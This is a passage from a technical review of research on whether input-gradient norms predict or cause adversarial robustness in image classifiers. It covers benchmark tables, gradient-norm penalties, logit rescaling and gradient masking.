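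Croce and colleagues also compared networks with the same architecture layer by layer. The two most robust networks were the smoothest at the output, but in the middle layers only the ordinarily trained network was less smooth. They suggest that this may be because these two networks used a different activation function. When they rescaled the outputs of each layer to unit length, the smoothness of all the robust networks was within the same order of magnitude.

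That rescaling addresses a general problem with Lipschitz constants, which is that they depend on the scale of the logits. Halving all of a network's logits halves its Lipschitz constant at the output but doesn't change its predictions, so its robust accuracy under a perfect attack stays the same. Most of the L-infinity-robust networks on RobustBench are underconfident, which may mean that their logits are small. Some of the relation between smoothness and robustness could therefore be due to the scale of the logits.

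### Robust against fragile, and robust against robust

The gradient norm looks like a much better predictor of robustness when an ordinary network is compared with a robust one. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on 10,000 ImageNet validation images for six published networks. These were an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of three architectures: ResNet-50 and the Swin transformers Swin-B and the larger Swin-L. The attack budget was 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet.

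| Network | Training | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Mean gradient norm | Mean where PGD failed | Mean where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 0% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 34.96% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.16% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
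| Swin-L | Adversarial | 59.56% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The ordinary Swin-B has a gradient norm of 3,892 and the robust one 37, a ratio of about 104. The ratios for the other two pairs are 53 and 71. These differences are large enough to tell the ordinary networks from the robust ones without careful statistical analysis.

The gradient norms of the three robust networks are much closer together, at 57, 37 and 34. Their order matches the order of robust accuracy, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The networks also differ in architecture, size and clean accuracy, any of which could explain why the transformers are more robust than the ResNet. The two robust transformers differ by only 10% in gradient norm and 3.4 points in robust accuracy.

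The second comparison is harder because the first-order estimate of the input margin depends on the logit margin as well as the gradient. Suppose logit margins typically differ by a factor of two between networks. If one network's gradients are a hundred times larger, its estimated input margin will be smaller even if its logit margin is twice as large. If its gradients are only 10% larger, the logit margins will usually determine which network is more robust. Differences in curvature add similar uncertainty.

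The results of Kim and colleagues show a similar pattern for another measure. Cross-entropy on perturbed training images correlated with robust accuracy across all the networks (τ = −0.58), but it explained at most 4% of the variance among the more robust ones. The comparison is imperfect because the second figure comes from a straight-line fit, and the best test results occurred at intermediate cross-entropy values, between 0.5 and 1. Still, it suggests that much of a measure's success on a mixed collection can come from separating networks with some robustness from those with almost none.

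The three ordinary networks in the table also cannot be used to test whether the gradient norm ranks such networks by robustness. Their gradient norms range from 2,408 to 3,892, but all three have a robust accuracy of zero at this budget. A test would require a much smaller budget, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, or a measurement of the distance to the decision boundary.

### Which pictures are vulnerable

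Ranking pictures within one network avoids some of these difficulties, since the architecture, training and logit scale are the same for every picture. The last two columns of the table show a simple version of this test. In the robust Swin-B, the average gradient norm was 11 on pictures where ten-step PGD failed and 76 where it succeeded. In the other two robust networks, the average was about 7 and 11 times as large where the attack succeeded as where it failed.

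Part of that contrast arises because the "succeeded" group includes pictures that the network gets wrong even without the attack. The robust Swin-B misclassified 23% of clean pictures and 41% of perturbed ones, so more than half of the "succeeded" group were errors before the attack. The loss gradient tends to be large on such pictures because the network gives a high probability to a wrong class. A fairer test would use only pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and the contrast would probably be smaller.

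Gradient norms also can't be compared between networks to judge which images are vulnerable. In the ordinary Swin-B, the images that survived PGD had an average norm of 546, seven times the average for the images that PGD fooled in the robust Swin-B, so no single threshold could identify the vulnerable images in both.

For the ordinary networks, surviving PGD is weak evidence of robustness. PGD failed on only 25 pictures (0.25%) for the ordinary ResNet-50, and AutoAttack succeeded on all of them. Their average gradient norm was 0.03, and these tiny gradients apparently stopped PGD from finding adversarial examples that existed, as in other cases of saturated loss.

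The loss gradient can vary between pictures even when the classifier is equally steep at all of them. In a linear classifier with two classes, the slope of the logit margin is the same at every picture, but the loss gradient equals that slope multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. With a slope of 1, a picture with a logit margin of 1 has a gradient norm of 0.27, and a picture with a margin of 3 has one of 0.05. The gradient norm ranks the pictures perfectly by their distance from the boundary, but only because it reflects the logit margin. A good ranking of pictures is therefore weak evidence that steepness makes some of them vulnerable.

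Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, tested a related measure on CIFAR-10. They computed the L2 norm of the loss gradient at each image after every epoch and averaged it over training. They call images with a low average "easy" and those with a high average "hard". They attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 with 20-step PGD, taking the images in order from easy to hard.

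Accuracy under attack fell roughly in a straight line from the easiest training pictures to the hardest, and it fell on test pictures too. The attack budget was 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual 8/255, which is reasonable because an ordinary network would fail on nearly everything at the usual budget. The result supports using the gradient norm to predict which pictures are at risk. But an average over training also reflects how late the network learned a picture, so it isn't the gradient norm of the finished network. Ramesh and colleagues also didn't hold the logit margin fixed, so the problem with the linear classifier applies here too.

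Training new networks on only the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10, with ordinary training, gave 56.1% accuracy under the same weak attack, compared with 49.5% for a random 60%. Clean accuracy was lower, at 89.6% against 93.3%. With only 20% of the data, the random selection gave the more robust network. Under TRADES training and the full attack budget of 8/255, accuracy was 48.0% for the easiest 60% and 46.3% for a random 60%. These gains are modest, and they don't show that large gradients on the discarded pictures caused the vulnerability, because choosing different pictures changes many things besides the gradient norm.

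Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, looked more closely at what adversarial training does with hard pictures. They define difficulty differently, by how often the network misclassifies a picture during training. Their mathematical argument is about the gradient with respect to the network's weights, so their results relate only indirectly to the input-gradient norm, though both kinds of gradient are large when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

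In one experiment, Lee and colleagues took the 5,000 hardest of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and adversarially trained one network with them and one without. Robust accuracy on these pictures reached up to 100% for the first network and was 0% for the second. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest pictures was still robust on a large share of them. They conclude that adversarial training fits the hard pictures only by memorising them.

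This fits well with overfitting as an explanation of the robust generalization gap. Memorised images raise robust accuracy on the training set but not on new images of the same kind. The timing also fits, since robust accuracy on the test set began to drop when robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise, just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate. Lee and colleagues didn't measure input gradients during this process, so the link from memorisation to small gradients on training data remains a conjecture.

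Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Robust accuracy fell to 49.7% when the 10,000 easiest were removed instead. Removing hard images stopped helping beyond about 20% of the data, when robust accuracy started to decline.

They also trained networks on the hard pictures alone. Ordinary training on the 10,000 hardest gave 77.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest gave only 19.9% clean accuracy and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% on the easiest. Random guessing would give 10%. The hard pictures clearly contain enough information for ordinary classification, but an attacker at this budget can override most of it. Difficulty in this sense may therefore depend partly on the picture and not only on a particular network's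 slope.

### Newer measures

Several later papers propose predictors intended to improve on the gradient norm. In *Complexity Matters*, Khachaturov and Mullins (2024) used effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. They computed it for several families of published networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and for networks trained with the software and methods of Kim and colleagues. Networks with lower effective dimensionality generally had higher accuracy under attack relative to their clean accuracy. For the networks trained with Kim and colleagues' methods, a linear fit explained at least 73% of the variance for each architecture after outliers were removed. Among the published networks, the ResNets on ImageNet and VGG, an older convolutional family, on the CIFAR datasets didn't fit the trend. Khachaturov and Mullins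 didn't test the gradient norm, so their results don't show which measure predicts robustness better.

*Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* defines an index that combines the size of each layer's weights with the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. It reports that the index correlates strongly with the robust generalization gap during adversarial training. Like effective dimensionality, the index describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights rather than in the input.

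*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the gradient norm. It measures how fast a network's predicted probabilities can change as the input moves. For a small perturbation δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, is approximately ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix at the original input. The largest eigenvalue of F therefore determines the largest change that a perturbation of a given L2 length can cause. Computing this eigenvalue doesn't require the correct label, unlike computing the loss gradient.

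With two classes, this eigenvalue is p(1 − p) times the squared L2 norm of the margin gradient, where p is the probability of either class, so it depends on both steepness and confidence. For the cat picture, with a logit margin of 3 and a margin gradient of L2 norm 2.8, it is about 0.35. Doubling all the logits doubles the gradient norm, but it also makes the network so confident that the eigenvalue falls to about 0.08. The picture is exactly as vulnerable as before, because the decision boundary hasn't moved.

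Zhang and colleagues tested four architectures on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The average eigenvalue was 2.18 for a DenseNet, 0.77 for a ResNet-18, 0.61 for a vision transformer and 0.09 for a VGG network. The VGG network had the lowest eigenvalue and was also the hardest to attack, with a PGD success rate of 56%. But PGD succeeded most often against the transformer (97%), which had the second-lowest eigenvalue. Ranking the models by eigenvalue gave the correct order of vulnerability for four of the six pairs.

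They discount the PGD results because they had trained the networks against a different attack, Carlini-Wagner (CW). That doesn't seem a good reason, since robust accuracy depends on the strongest attack tried. In a separate comparison, training a ResNet-18 against CW reduced its average eigenvalue by about two-thirds and the CW success rate from 94% to 30%. PGD still succeeded 87% of the time, so anyone relying on the eigenvalue would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

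The ranking also depends on how the eigenvalue is averaged. Zhang and colleagues also averaged its reciprocal, and by this measure the ResNet-18 was more robust than the transformer, the reverse of the order under the first average. A few images with eigenvalues close to zero can dominate an average of reciprocals, which is probably why the VGG network scored 97,686 and the ResNet-18 only 125.

Zhang and colleagues also derived a theoretical ranking of architectures from upper bounds on their sensitivity. The VGG network ranked second from the bottom, although it was the most robust in the CIFAR-10 experiment. They present the Fisher measure as a diagnostic tool to use alongside attacks, not in place of them, and didn't rank the networks on RobustBench because of the computation required. On CIFAR-100, computing the measure took longer than running PGD.

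In *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025) try to predict a network's robustness before training it. Their proxy is an upper bound on the adversarial loss, calculated from the network's initial weights. It is meant to speed up the automated search for robust architectures, which otherwise requires training many candidates. They report a search more than 20 times faster than the best earlier methods, and a stronger correlation with robustness than other proxies that need no training.

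Such a proxy predicts something narrower than the gradient norm of a trained network does. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of networks, the typical gradient at initialization is the same whatever the depth and width, so a useful proxy has to draw on more than that gradient. Feng and colleagues justify their proxy with a theory of how very wide networks learn and with the shape of the loss around the input. The proxy can help to choose between architectures. But an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one can start from identical weights and would then receive the same score, even though the first ends with a robust accuracy of zero and the second with 35%.

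## Whether lowering the gradient norm makes a classifier robust

The most direct test of whether large gradients cause vulnerability is to train a network to have small ones and then attack it with adversarial examples. Researchers have tried this since at least 2017. For several years the results were clearly worse than those of adversarial training, but on newer architectures they are close.

### Adding the gradient to the loss

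The method adds a penalty on the gradient to the ordinary training loss. For each picture x, training minimises

L(x) + λ‖∇L(x)‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions leave out the square, and versions aimed at L-infinity attacks use the L1 norm.

Training with a gradient-norm penalty requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to each weight. Double backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then differentiates the norm of that gradient with respect to the weights. This requires second derivatives, which make each training step slower.

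Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes through the network per batch of images when training with the gradient-norm penalty, compared with two for ordinary training (one forward and one backward) and eight for adversarial training with a three-step attack. On their hardware, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 0.75 with ordinary training and 2.94 with adversarial training. The overhead varies with the set-up. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that training with explicit penalties of this kind was about four times slower than standard training.

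In *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Finlay and Oberman (2019) use finite differences to avoid second derivatives. They take a short step of length h from the image in the direction of the gradient, measure how much the loss rises, and divide by h. On CIFAR-10 networks this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation. The rise also includes any steepening of the loss along the step, so the method penalises curvature as well as the gradient. Finlay and Oberman see this as an advantage, but it makes their results a less clean test of the gradient norm alone.

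### The early tests

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) applied double backpropagation to small convolutional networks that classified handwritten digits, house numbers and letters. They compared it with single-step adversarial training, mostly using single-step attacks. At large perturbation budgets, the penalised networks generally did best on adversarial examples made to fool other networks. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients, which are the ones that matter for robust accuracy. Ross and Doshi-Velez had also chosen λ by testing on examples made for other networks, which favours robustness to those examples.

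Eleven people also looked at some of the altered images. For handwritten digits, they thought the attacker's intended label was the most plausible for 16.4% of the images that fooled the penalised network, but for only 2.0% of those that fooled an ordinary network. The study was small, but it suggests that attacks on the penalised network more often had to change what the picture showed.

Finlay and Oberman worked out when a small gradient is enough to guarantee robustness. Let m be the margin by which the correct class leads at a picture, ‖g‖ the dual norm of the margin's gradient there, and ω(ε) the most by which the first-order estimate can understate the fall in the margin within a distance ε. No perturbation of size ε can change the predicted class if

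(m − ω(ε)) ÷ ‖g‖ ≥ ε.

The cat picture has a logit margin of 3 and a margin gradient with L1 norm 154. If ω is 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, the left side is 4.1/255, which exceeds the budget, so the picture is safe. Raising ω to 0.7 lowers the left side to 3.8/255, and the guarantee fails. A large margin, a small gradient and a small ω all help, but an exact gradient penalty directly targets only the gradient.

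Nobody can compute ω exactly for a deep network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, which means the resulting bounds are not guaranteed to hold. For one CIFAR-10 network, the condition implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but their attacks produced an error rate of 58.7%.

The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with the squared L1 norm of the input gradient as the penalty, then tested on 1,000 images with four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The table gives accuracy against the most effective of the four attacks on each image.

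| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

The stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 1% to 41%, and training with it took less than half as long as adversarial training. But adversarial training at 8/255 produced a network whose accuracy was 13 percentage points higher under attack at that budget and 7 points lower on clean images.

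Against L2 attacks, the strongly penalised network beat both adversarially trained ones. Its average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the better of the two. This comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarially trained networks were trained on L-infinity attacks while the penalty used the L2 norm.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the penalty in 34 hours on four graphics cards, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. Under adversarial perturbations of size 2/255, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 47% of images, compared with 10% without the penalty. At 8/255, this fell to 4% with the penalty. They lacked the resources to train an ImageNet network adversarially for comparison.

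Researchers considered the penalty inferior to adversarial training because of results like these. It was weaker at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and nobody had shown competitive results with it on ImageNet. Researchers also distrusted small gradients, because several earlier defences had masked gradients without making the network robust. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this with defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. On two of their three datasets, the gradients of the distilled networks vanished, so the single-step attack left the images unchanged, but adversarial examples made for other networks still fooled the distilled networks.

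### A Swin transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the penalty again on a modern transformer. They started from a Swin-B that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way and trained it for another 100 epochs to minimise

0.8 × L(x) + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖∇L(x)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 adjusts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. Apart from its weight of 1.2, the second term is the first-order estimate of how much an attack at the full budget raises the loss. They also trained a network adversarially from the same kind of starting point, using a three-step attack.

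| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network trained only on unperturbed images, but it reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy with 63% of the computation per batch. The difference in robust accuracy was 4.5 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and almost disappeared at smaller budgets, though an adversarially trained network might do better at those budgets if it trained on smaller perturbations. Increasing the penalty's weight raised the penalised network's robust accuracy to 52.48% and lowered its clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

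Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result. AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in its other attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points. If the penalised network's gradients were masked, we would also expect adversarial examples made for another network to fool it more often than examples made with its own gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested it on examples made for the adversarially trained network, and these fooled it less often. It classified 63.6% of them correctly, compared with 54% under PGD on its own gradients.

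On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network reached 39.6% robust accuracy with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was 8 points higher with the penalty. But the adversarially trained baseline was weak, since the 2017 network from Mądry's group scores 44.04% under AutoAttack.

To first order, the gradient-norm penalty is nearly equivalent to training on single-step attacks, but the two behaved very differently on the Swin transformer. Midway through single-step training, the network withstood single-step attacks on 52% of images but 100-step PGD on only 9.8%. The penalised network never collapsed in this way. A single-step attack tests the loss at only one point, usually at the edge of the perturbation budget, so a network can probably learn to classify that point correctly while still misclassifying points between it and the original image.

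### Smooth activation functions

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that earlier penalties had done badly because of ReLU. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so the input gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Gradient descent on the penalty cannot account for these jumps. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape to ReLU, but their slopes change smoothly.

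They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced every ReLU with one of the smooth functions. This reduced its accuracy to zero, so they retrained it for three epochs, and did the same for the ReLU version to keep the comparison fair. They then trained copies of each version for 50 epochs, some with the penalty and others adversarially.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack, 4/255 | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: AutoAttack, 4/255 |
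|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching to a smooth activation function added 23 to 24 points of robust accuracy with the gradient-norm penalty, but only 1 to 2 points with adversarial training. This is good evidence that whether the penalty works can depend on the activation function.

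The penalised ReLU network got only 17% of clean pictures right, so its training had failed, and the result doesn't show that a ReLU network with small gradients would be fragile. Finlay and Oberman had trained ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 with much more success. Their finite differences may have helped, since they measure the loss a short distance away and can register some of the jumps in the gradient. The optimiser also matters. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed under a strong penalty unless they were trained with an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

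### What else the penalty changes

The Swin experiment is much better evidence of causation than a correlation across published models. The architecture and the initial training were the same, and adding the penalty raised robust accuracy from zero to 52%. Smaller logits can't explain this increase, since rescaling them changes no predictions.

But the penalty changed more than the gradient norm. The gradient's average L2 norm fell from 28.7 to 0.31. The average curvature at clean pictures, measured by the norm of the matrix of second derivatives, also fell, from about a million to 0.79, although the objective has no curvature term. Clean accuracy fell by 6 points. The penalty may also have changed the logit margins and the features, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues didn't report. The experiment shows that training for small gradients can make a network robust, but not how much of the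 gain in robustness comes from the small gradients themselves.

The gradient norm on clean images does not seem to be enough to explain robustness. Both robust Swin networks had an average L2 gradient norm of 0.31, but the adversarially trained one was 4.5 points more robust, perhaps because its gradient grows more slowly as an attack moves away from the original image.

Adversarial training also doesn't always lower the gradient norm. Ross and Doshi-Velez found similar gradient sizes in adversarially and ordinarily trained networks, though they trained only against single-step attacks. Ramesh and colleagues averaged each CIFAR-10 image's gradient norm over the course of training and found that fewer images had a low average under adversarial training. This may be because adversarially trained networks stay less confident on their training images, so the loss flattens less there. The slope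 of the logit margin could still have fallen in both studies.

### Moving the gradient onto edges

The gradients of robust networks differ from those of ordinary networks in location as well as size. In the ordinary Swin, large gradients tended to fall on flat areas of the image, with a correlation of −0.44 between gradient size and edge strength (on logarithmic scales). In both robust networks, they tended to fall on edges, with a correlation of +0.57.

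Such differences may be side effects of robustness. For example, the adversarially trained network had unusually small gradients in the green colour channel. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the penalty on green-channel gradients, robust accuracy fell from 51.66% to 51.38%.

To test the role of edges, they trained a network with a penalty that is lower when a logit's gradient points in the same direction as a map of the image's edges. The penalty uses cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length. The network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.02% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. They present this as a way to make a network robust that doesn't depend on the gradient norm.

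That conclusion goes too far, because the gradient norm may have fallen even though the penalty doesn't target it. The paper doesn't report the norm. In the first-order account, it doesn't matter whether the pixels with large gradients are on the object or in the background. A network with 35% robust accuracy very probably has much smaller input gradients, relative to its logit margins, than an ordinary Swin-B, which has no robust accuracy.

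Concentrating the gradient on fewer pixels would not by itself account for the roughly hundredfold difference in L1 norm between the published ordinary and robust Swin-B networks. If the L2 norm stays the same and the gradient is concentrated on a fifth of the pixels, the L1 norm falls only by a factor of about 2.2.

A failed variant also provides evidence against the location of the gradients as the cause of robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to match the absolute size of its gradients to the edges, ignoring their signs. The sizes came to match, but the signs flipped rapidly between nearby pixels and the network wasn't robust. The edge result therefore shows that a network can become robust without a direct penalty on the norm, but it gives little reason to think that the norm, relative to the logit margin, no longer matters.

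### Newer penalties and training without input gradients

Several recent papers change what the penalty targets. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* penalises only the part of the gradient that varies rapidly from pixel to pixel. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reports that this more than doubles robustness under PGD with almost no loss of clean accuracy. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises a norm of the Jacobian that equals the largest L2 norm of any logit's gradient. It reports higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both on clean images and under PGD. These results agree with the larger experiments, but PGD scores are weaker evidence than AutoAttack scores for methods that alter gradients.

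*DREG* (2026) replaces the penalty on the full input gradient with a penalty on each layer, computed from the layer's weights and the slopes of its activation functions. This avoids differentiating through the whole network twice.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) shows mathematically that a penalty that forces the Jacobian to zero can make a classifier worse. The logits can then differ only through constant terms, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, limits the size of those terms.

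Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, describe an adversarial training method that doesn't compute input gradients. The method relies on a ReLU network being linear in the pixels as long as the same units stay active. At each ReLU layer, it subtracts the values before the ReLU from the values after it and passes the difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed. This gives one vector of logit changes per ReLU layer, and together these vectors describe the nonlinear part of the network's response near a given picture. Training adds random multiples of these vectors to the logits and penalises the network if its prediction changes.

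Running the same calculation backwards gives directions in pixel space. It gives seven for Johnson and Rim's network, which classifies 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. When Johnson and Rim removed the components along these seven directions from successful attacks, the attack success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.4%. Much of the attack's effect therefore comes from a few directions that the method can find without an input gradient.

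Training took 12.7 seconds per epoch, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 PGD steps. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with the L2 norm of each perturbation limited to a percentage of the image's L2 norm.

| Training | 2% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.63% | 71.47% | 17.54% |
| Without input gradients | 98.97% | 88.47% | 60.33% |
| Adversarial, 3 steps | 98.96% | 92.75% | 72.53% |
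| Adversarial, 40 steps | 99.02% | 93.69% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches adversarial training at budgets up to about 2%, but this isn't very informative because even the ordinary network loses less than one point there. The gains at 10% and 15% are more impressive, although adversarial training does clearly better at those budgets and is also ahead under L-infinity attacks. The experiments cover only handwritten digits.

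Training without input gradients is compatible with the idea that small gradients make networks robust. The penalised vectors shrank about a hundredfold during training. These vectors describe how the network responds near each picture, so the input gradients probably shrank too. Johnson and Rim didn't report the input-gradient norm before and after training, which would have shown directly whether they did.

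## When the gradient norm gives the wrong answer

Penalizing the input-gradient norm can make a network robust, but a small norm doesn't prove robustness, and a network with a larger norm can be more robust than one with a smaller norm. The norm can change while the decision boundary stays the same. It can also correctly measure the slope at an image when the slope is very different a short distance away.

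### Rescaled logits

Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number leaves its predicted classes and decision boundary unchanged, but can increase or decrease the norm of the loss gradient.

Take a classifier with two classes whose logit margin is c times the distance m from the boundary, with m negative for misclassified points. Its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−cm)), and the gradient of that loss has norm

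c ÷ (1 + e^(cm)).

This is the slope of the logit margin, c, times the probability of the wrong class.

| Logit scale c | Gradient norm at a correctly classified point, distance 1 | Gradient norm at a misclassified point, distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 0.00000004 | 20 |

At the correctly classified point, the norm peaks when c is about 1.3 and falls on both sides. The loss is flat when the logits are tiny, because the probabilities hardly change, and when they are huge, because the wrong class's probability is almost zero (saturation). The gradient norm at this point makes the classifier with c = 20 look millions of times more robust than the one with c = 1, but both have the same boundary.

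The average gradient norm over a dataset depends on how many points the classifier gets wrong. If all points lie at distance 1 from the decision boundary and 5% are misclassified, raising c from 1 to 20 raises the average from 0.29 to 1.0. On a training set with no misclassified points, the same change lowers the average from 0.27 to almost zero. Rescaling can therefore make a network look more robust on training data but less robust on test data.

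Saturation doesn't necessarily stop an attack. PGD normally uses only the gradient's direction, and at c = 20 the gradient still points straight at the boundary. But once the logit margin passes roughly 100, the wrong class's probability is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the gradient rounds to zero, as it did in the network by Atzmon and colleagues. PGD will then wrongly suggest that the network is robust, just as the gradient norm does, so a researcher can't use it to catch the norm's error.

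Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, was an early defence with this problem. It divides the logits by a large constant, called the temperature, during training but not afterwards. The network learns larger logits to compensate, so it becomes extremely confident once the division is removed. This probably explains why Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the gradients of distilled networks vanish.

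Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect by rescaling the logits of a language model already trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Attacks on text change words or characters, so there is no pixel gradient, but many use the predicted probabilities to choose those changes. Rescaling raised the model's average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% and left its clean accuracy at 89.0%. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 65.6% under a character-level attack, but only from 31.4% to 37.7% under one word-level attack.

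Networks can also become overconfident by accident. When Raina and colleagues normalised the gradients during otherwise ordinary training, average confidence rose to 99.96% and accuracy under the character-level attack rose to 59.1%. Three established adversarial training methods reached only 25–27% under the same attack, so without recalibration the network trained with normalised gradients would have wrongly appeared more robust than all three.

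Raina and colleagues report that most of the apparent robustness disappears when the rescaling is undone by dividing the logits by a suitable constant before the attack.

In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report an even larger gain on images. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 with the logits divided by a temperature, then removed the division before attacking the networks with perturbations of up to 8/255.

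| Training temperature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

A robust accuracy of 94% would be far above the best figure on RobustBench, and these networks had no adversarial training. The last column rules out 94%, since robust accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any attack within the budget. Even 37% is probably much too high, because the Carlini-Wagner attack wasn't strong in this set-up. It left 19% of pictures correctly classified in the ordinary network, while PGD fooled that network on every picture.

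Xuan and colleagues argue that their attacks reflect the network's true sensitivity because they use a temperature of 1, but a network trained at a high temperature saturates at that setting. The jump between temperatures 10 and 30 also fits saturation. If training brings the divided logit margin to about 5, the undivided margin is 50 at temperature 10 and 150 at temperature 30, and only the second is large enough for the gradient to round to zero. They instead attribute the robustness to features ending up equally far from every wrong class, which leaves PGD without a clear target. They acknowledge that the robustness doesn't hold against attacks that aim at one chosen class.

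### Masked gradients

Saturation is one cause of gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three forms that result from the design of a defence:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step with no useful slope or causes numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence adds randomness to the network or the input.
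- Exploding or vanishing gradients come from very long chains of computation, such as a defence that runs a network many times in a row.

A network can also learn during training to have misleading gradients, without any such step in its design.

Rounding and randomness distort the gradient norm in opposite directions. If a classifier first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 4, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but changes of 8 colour levels pass through the rounding nearly intact, so an attack of that size still works. If the classifier is random, the average squared norm of its gradient equals the squared norm of the average gradient plus the variance, so the noise makes the network look steeper than it is on average.

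Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, for example by averaging the gradient over many random runs, they defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. Adversarial training as done by Mądry's group was one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking.

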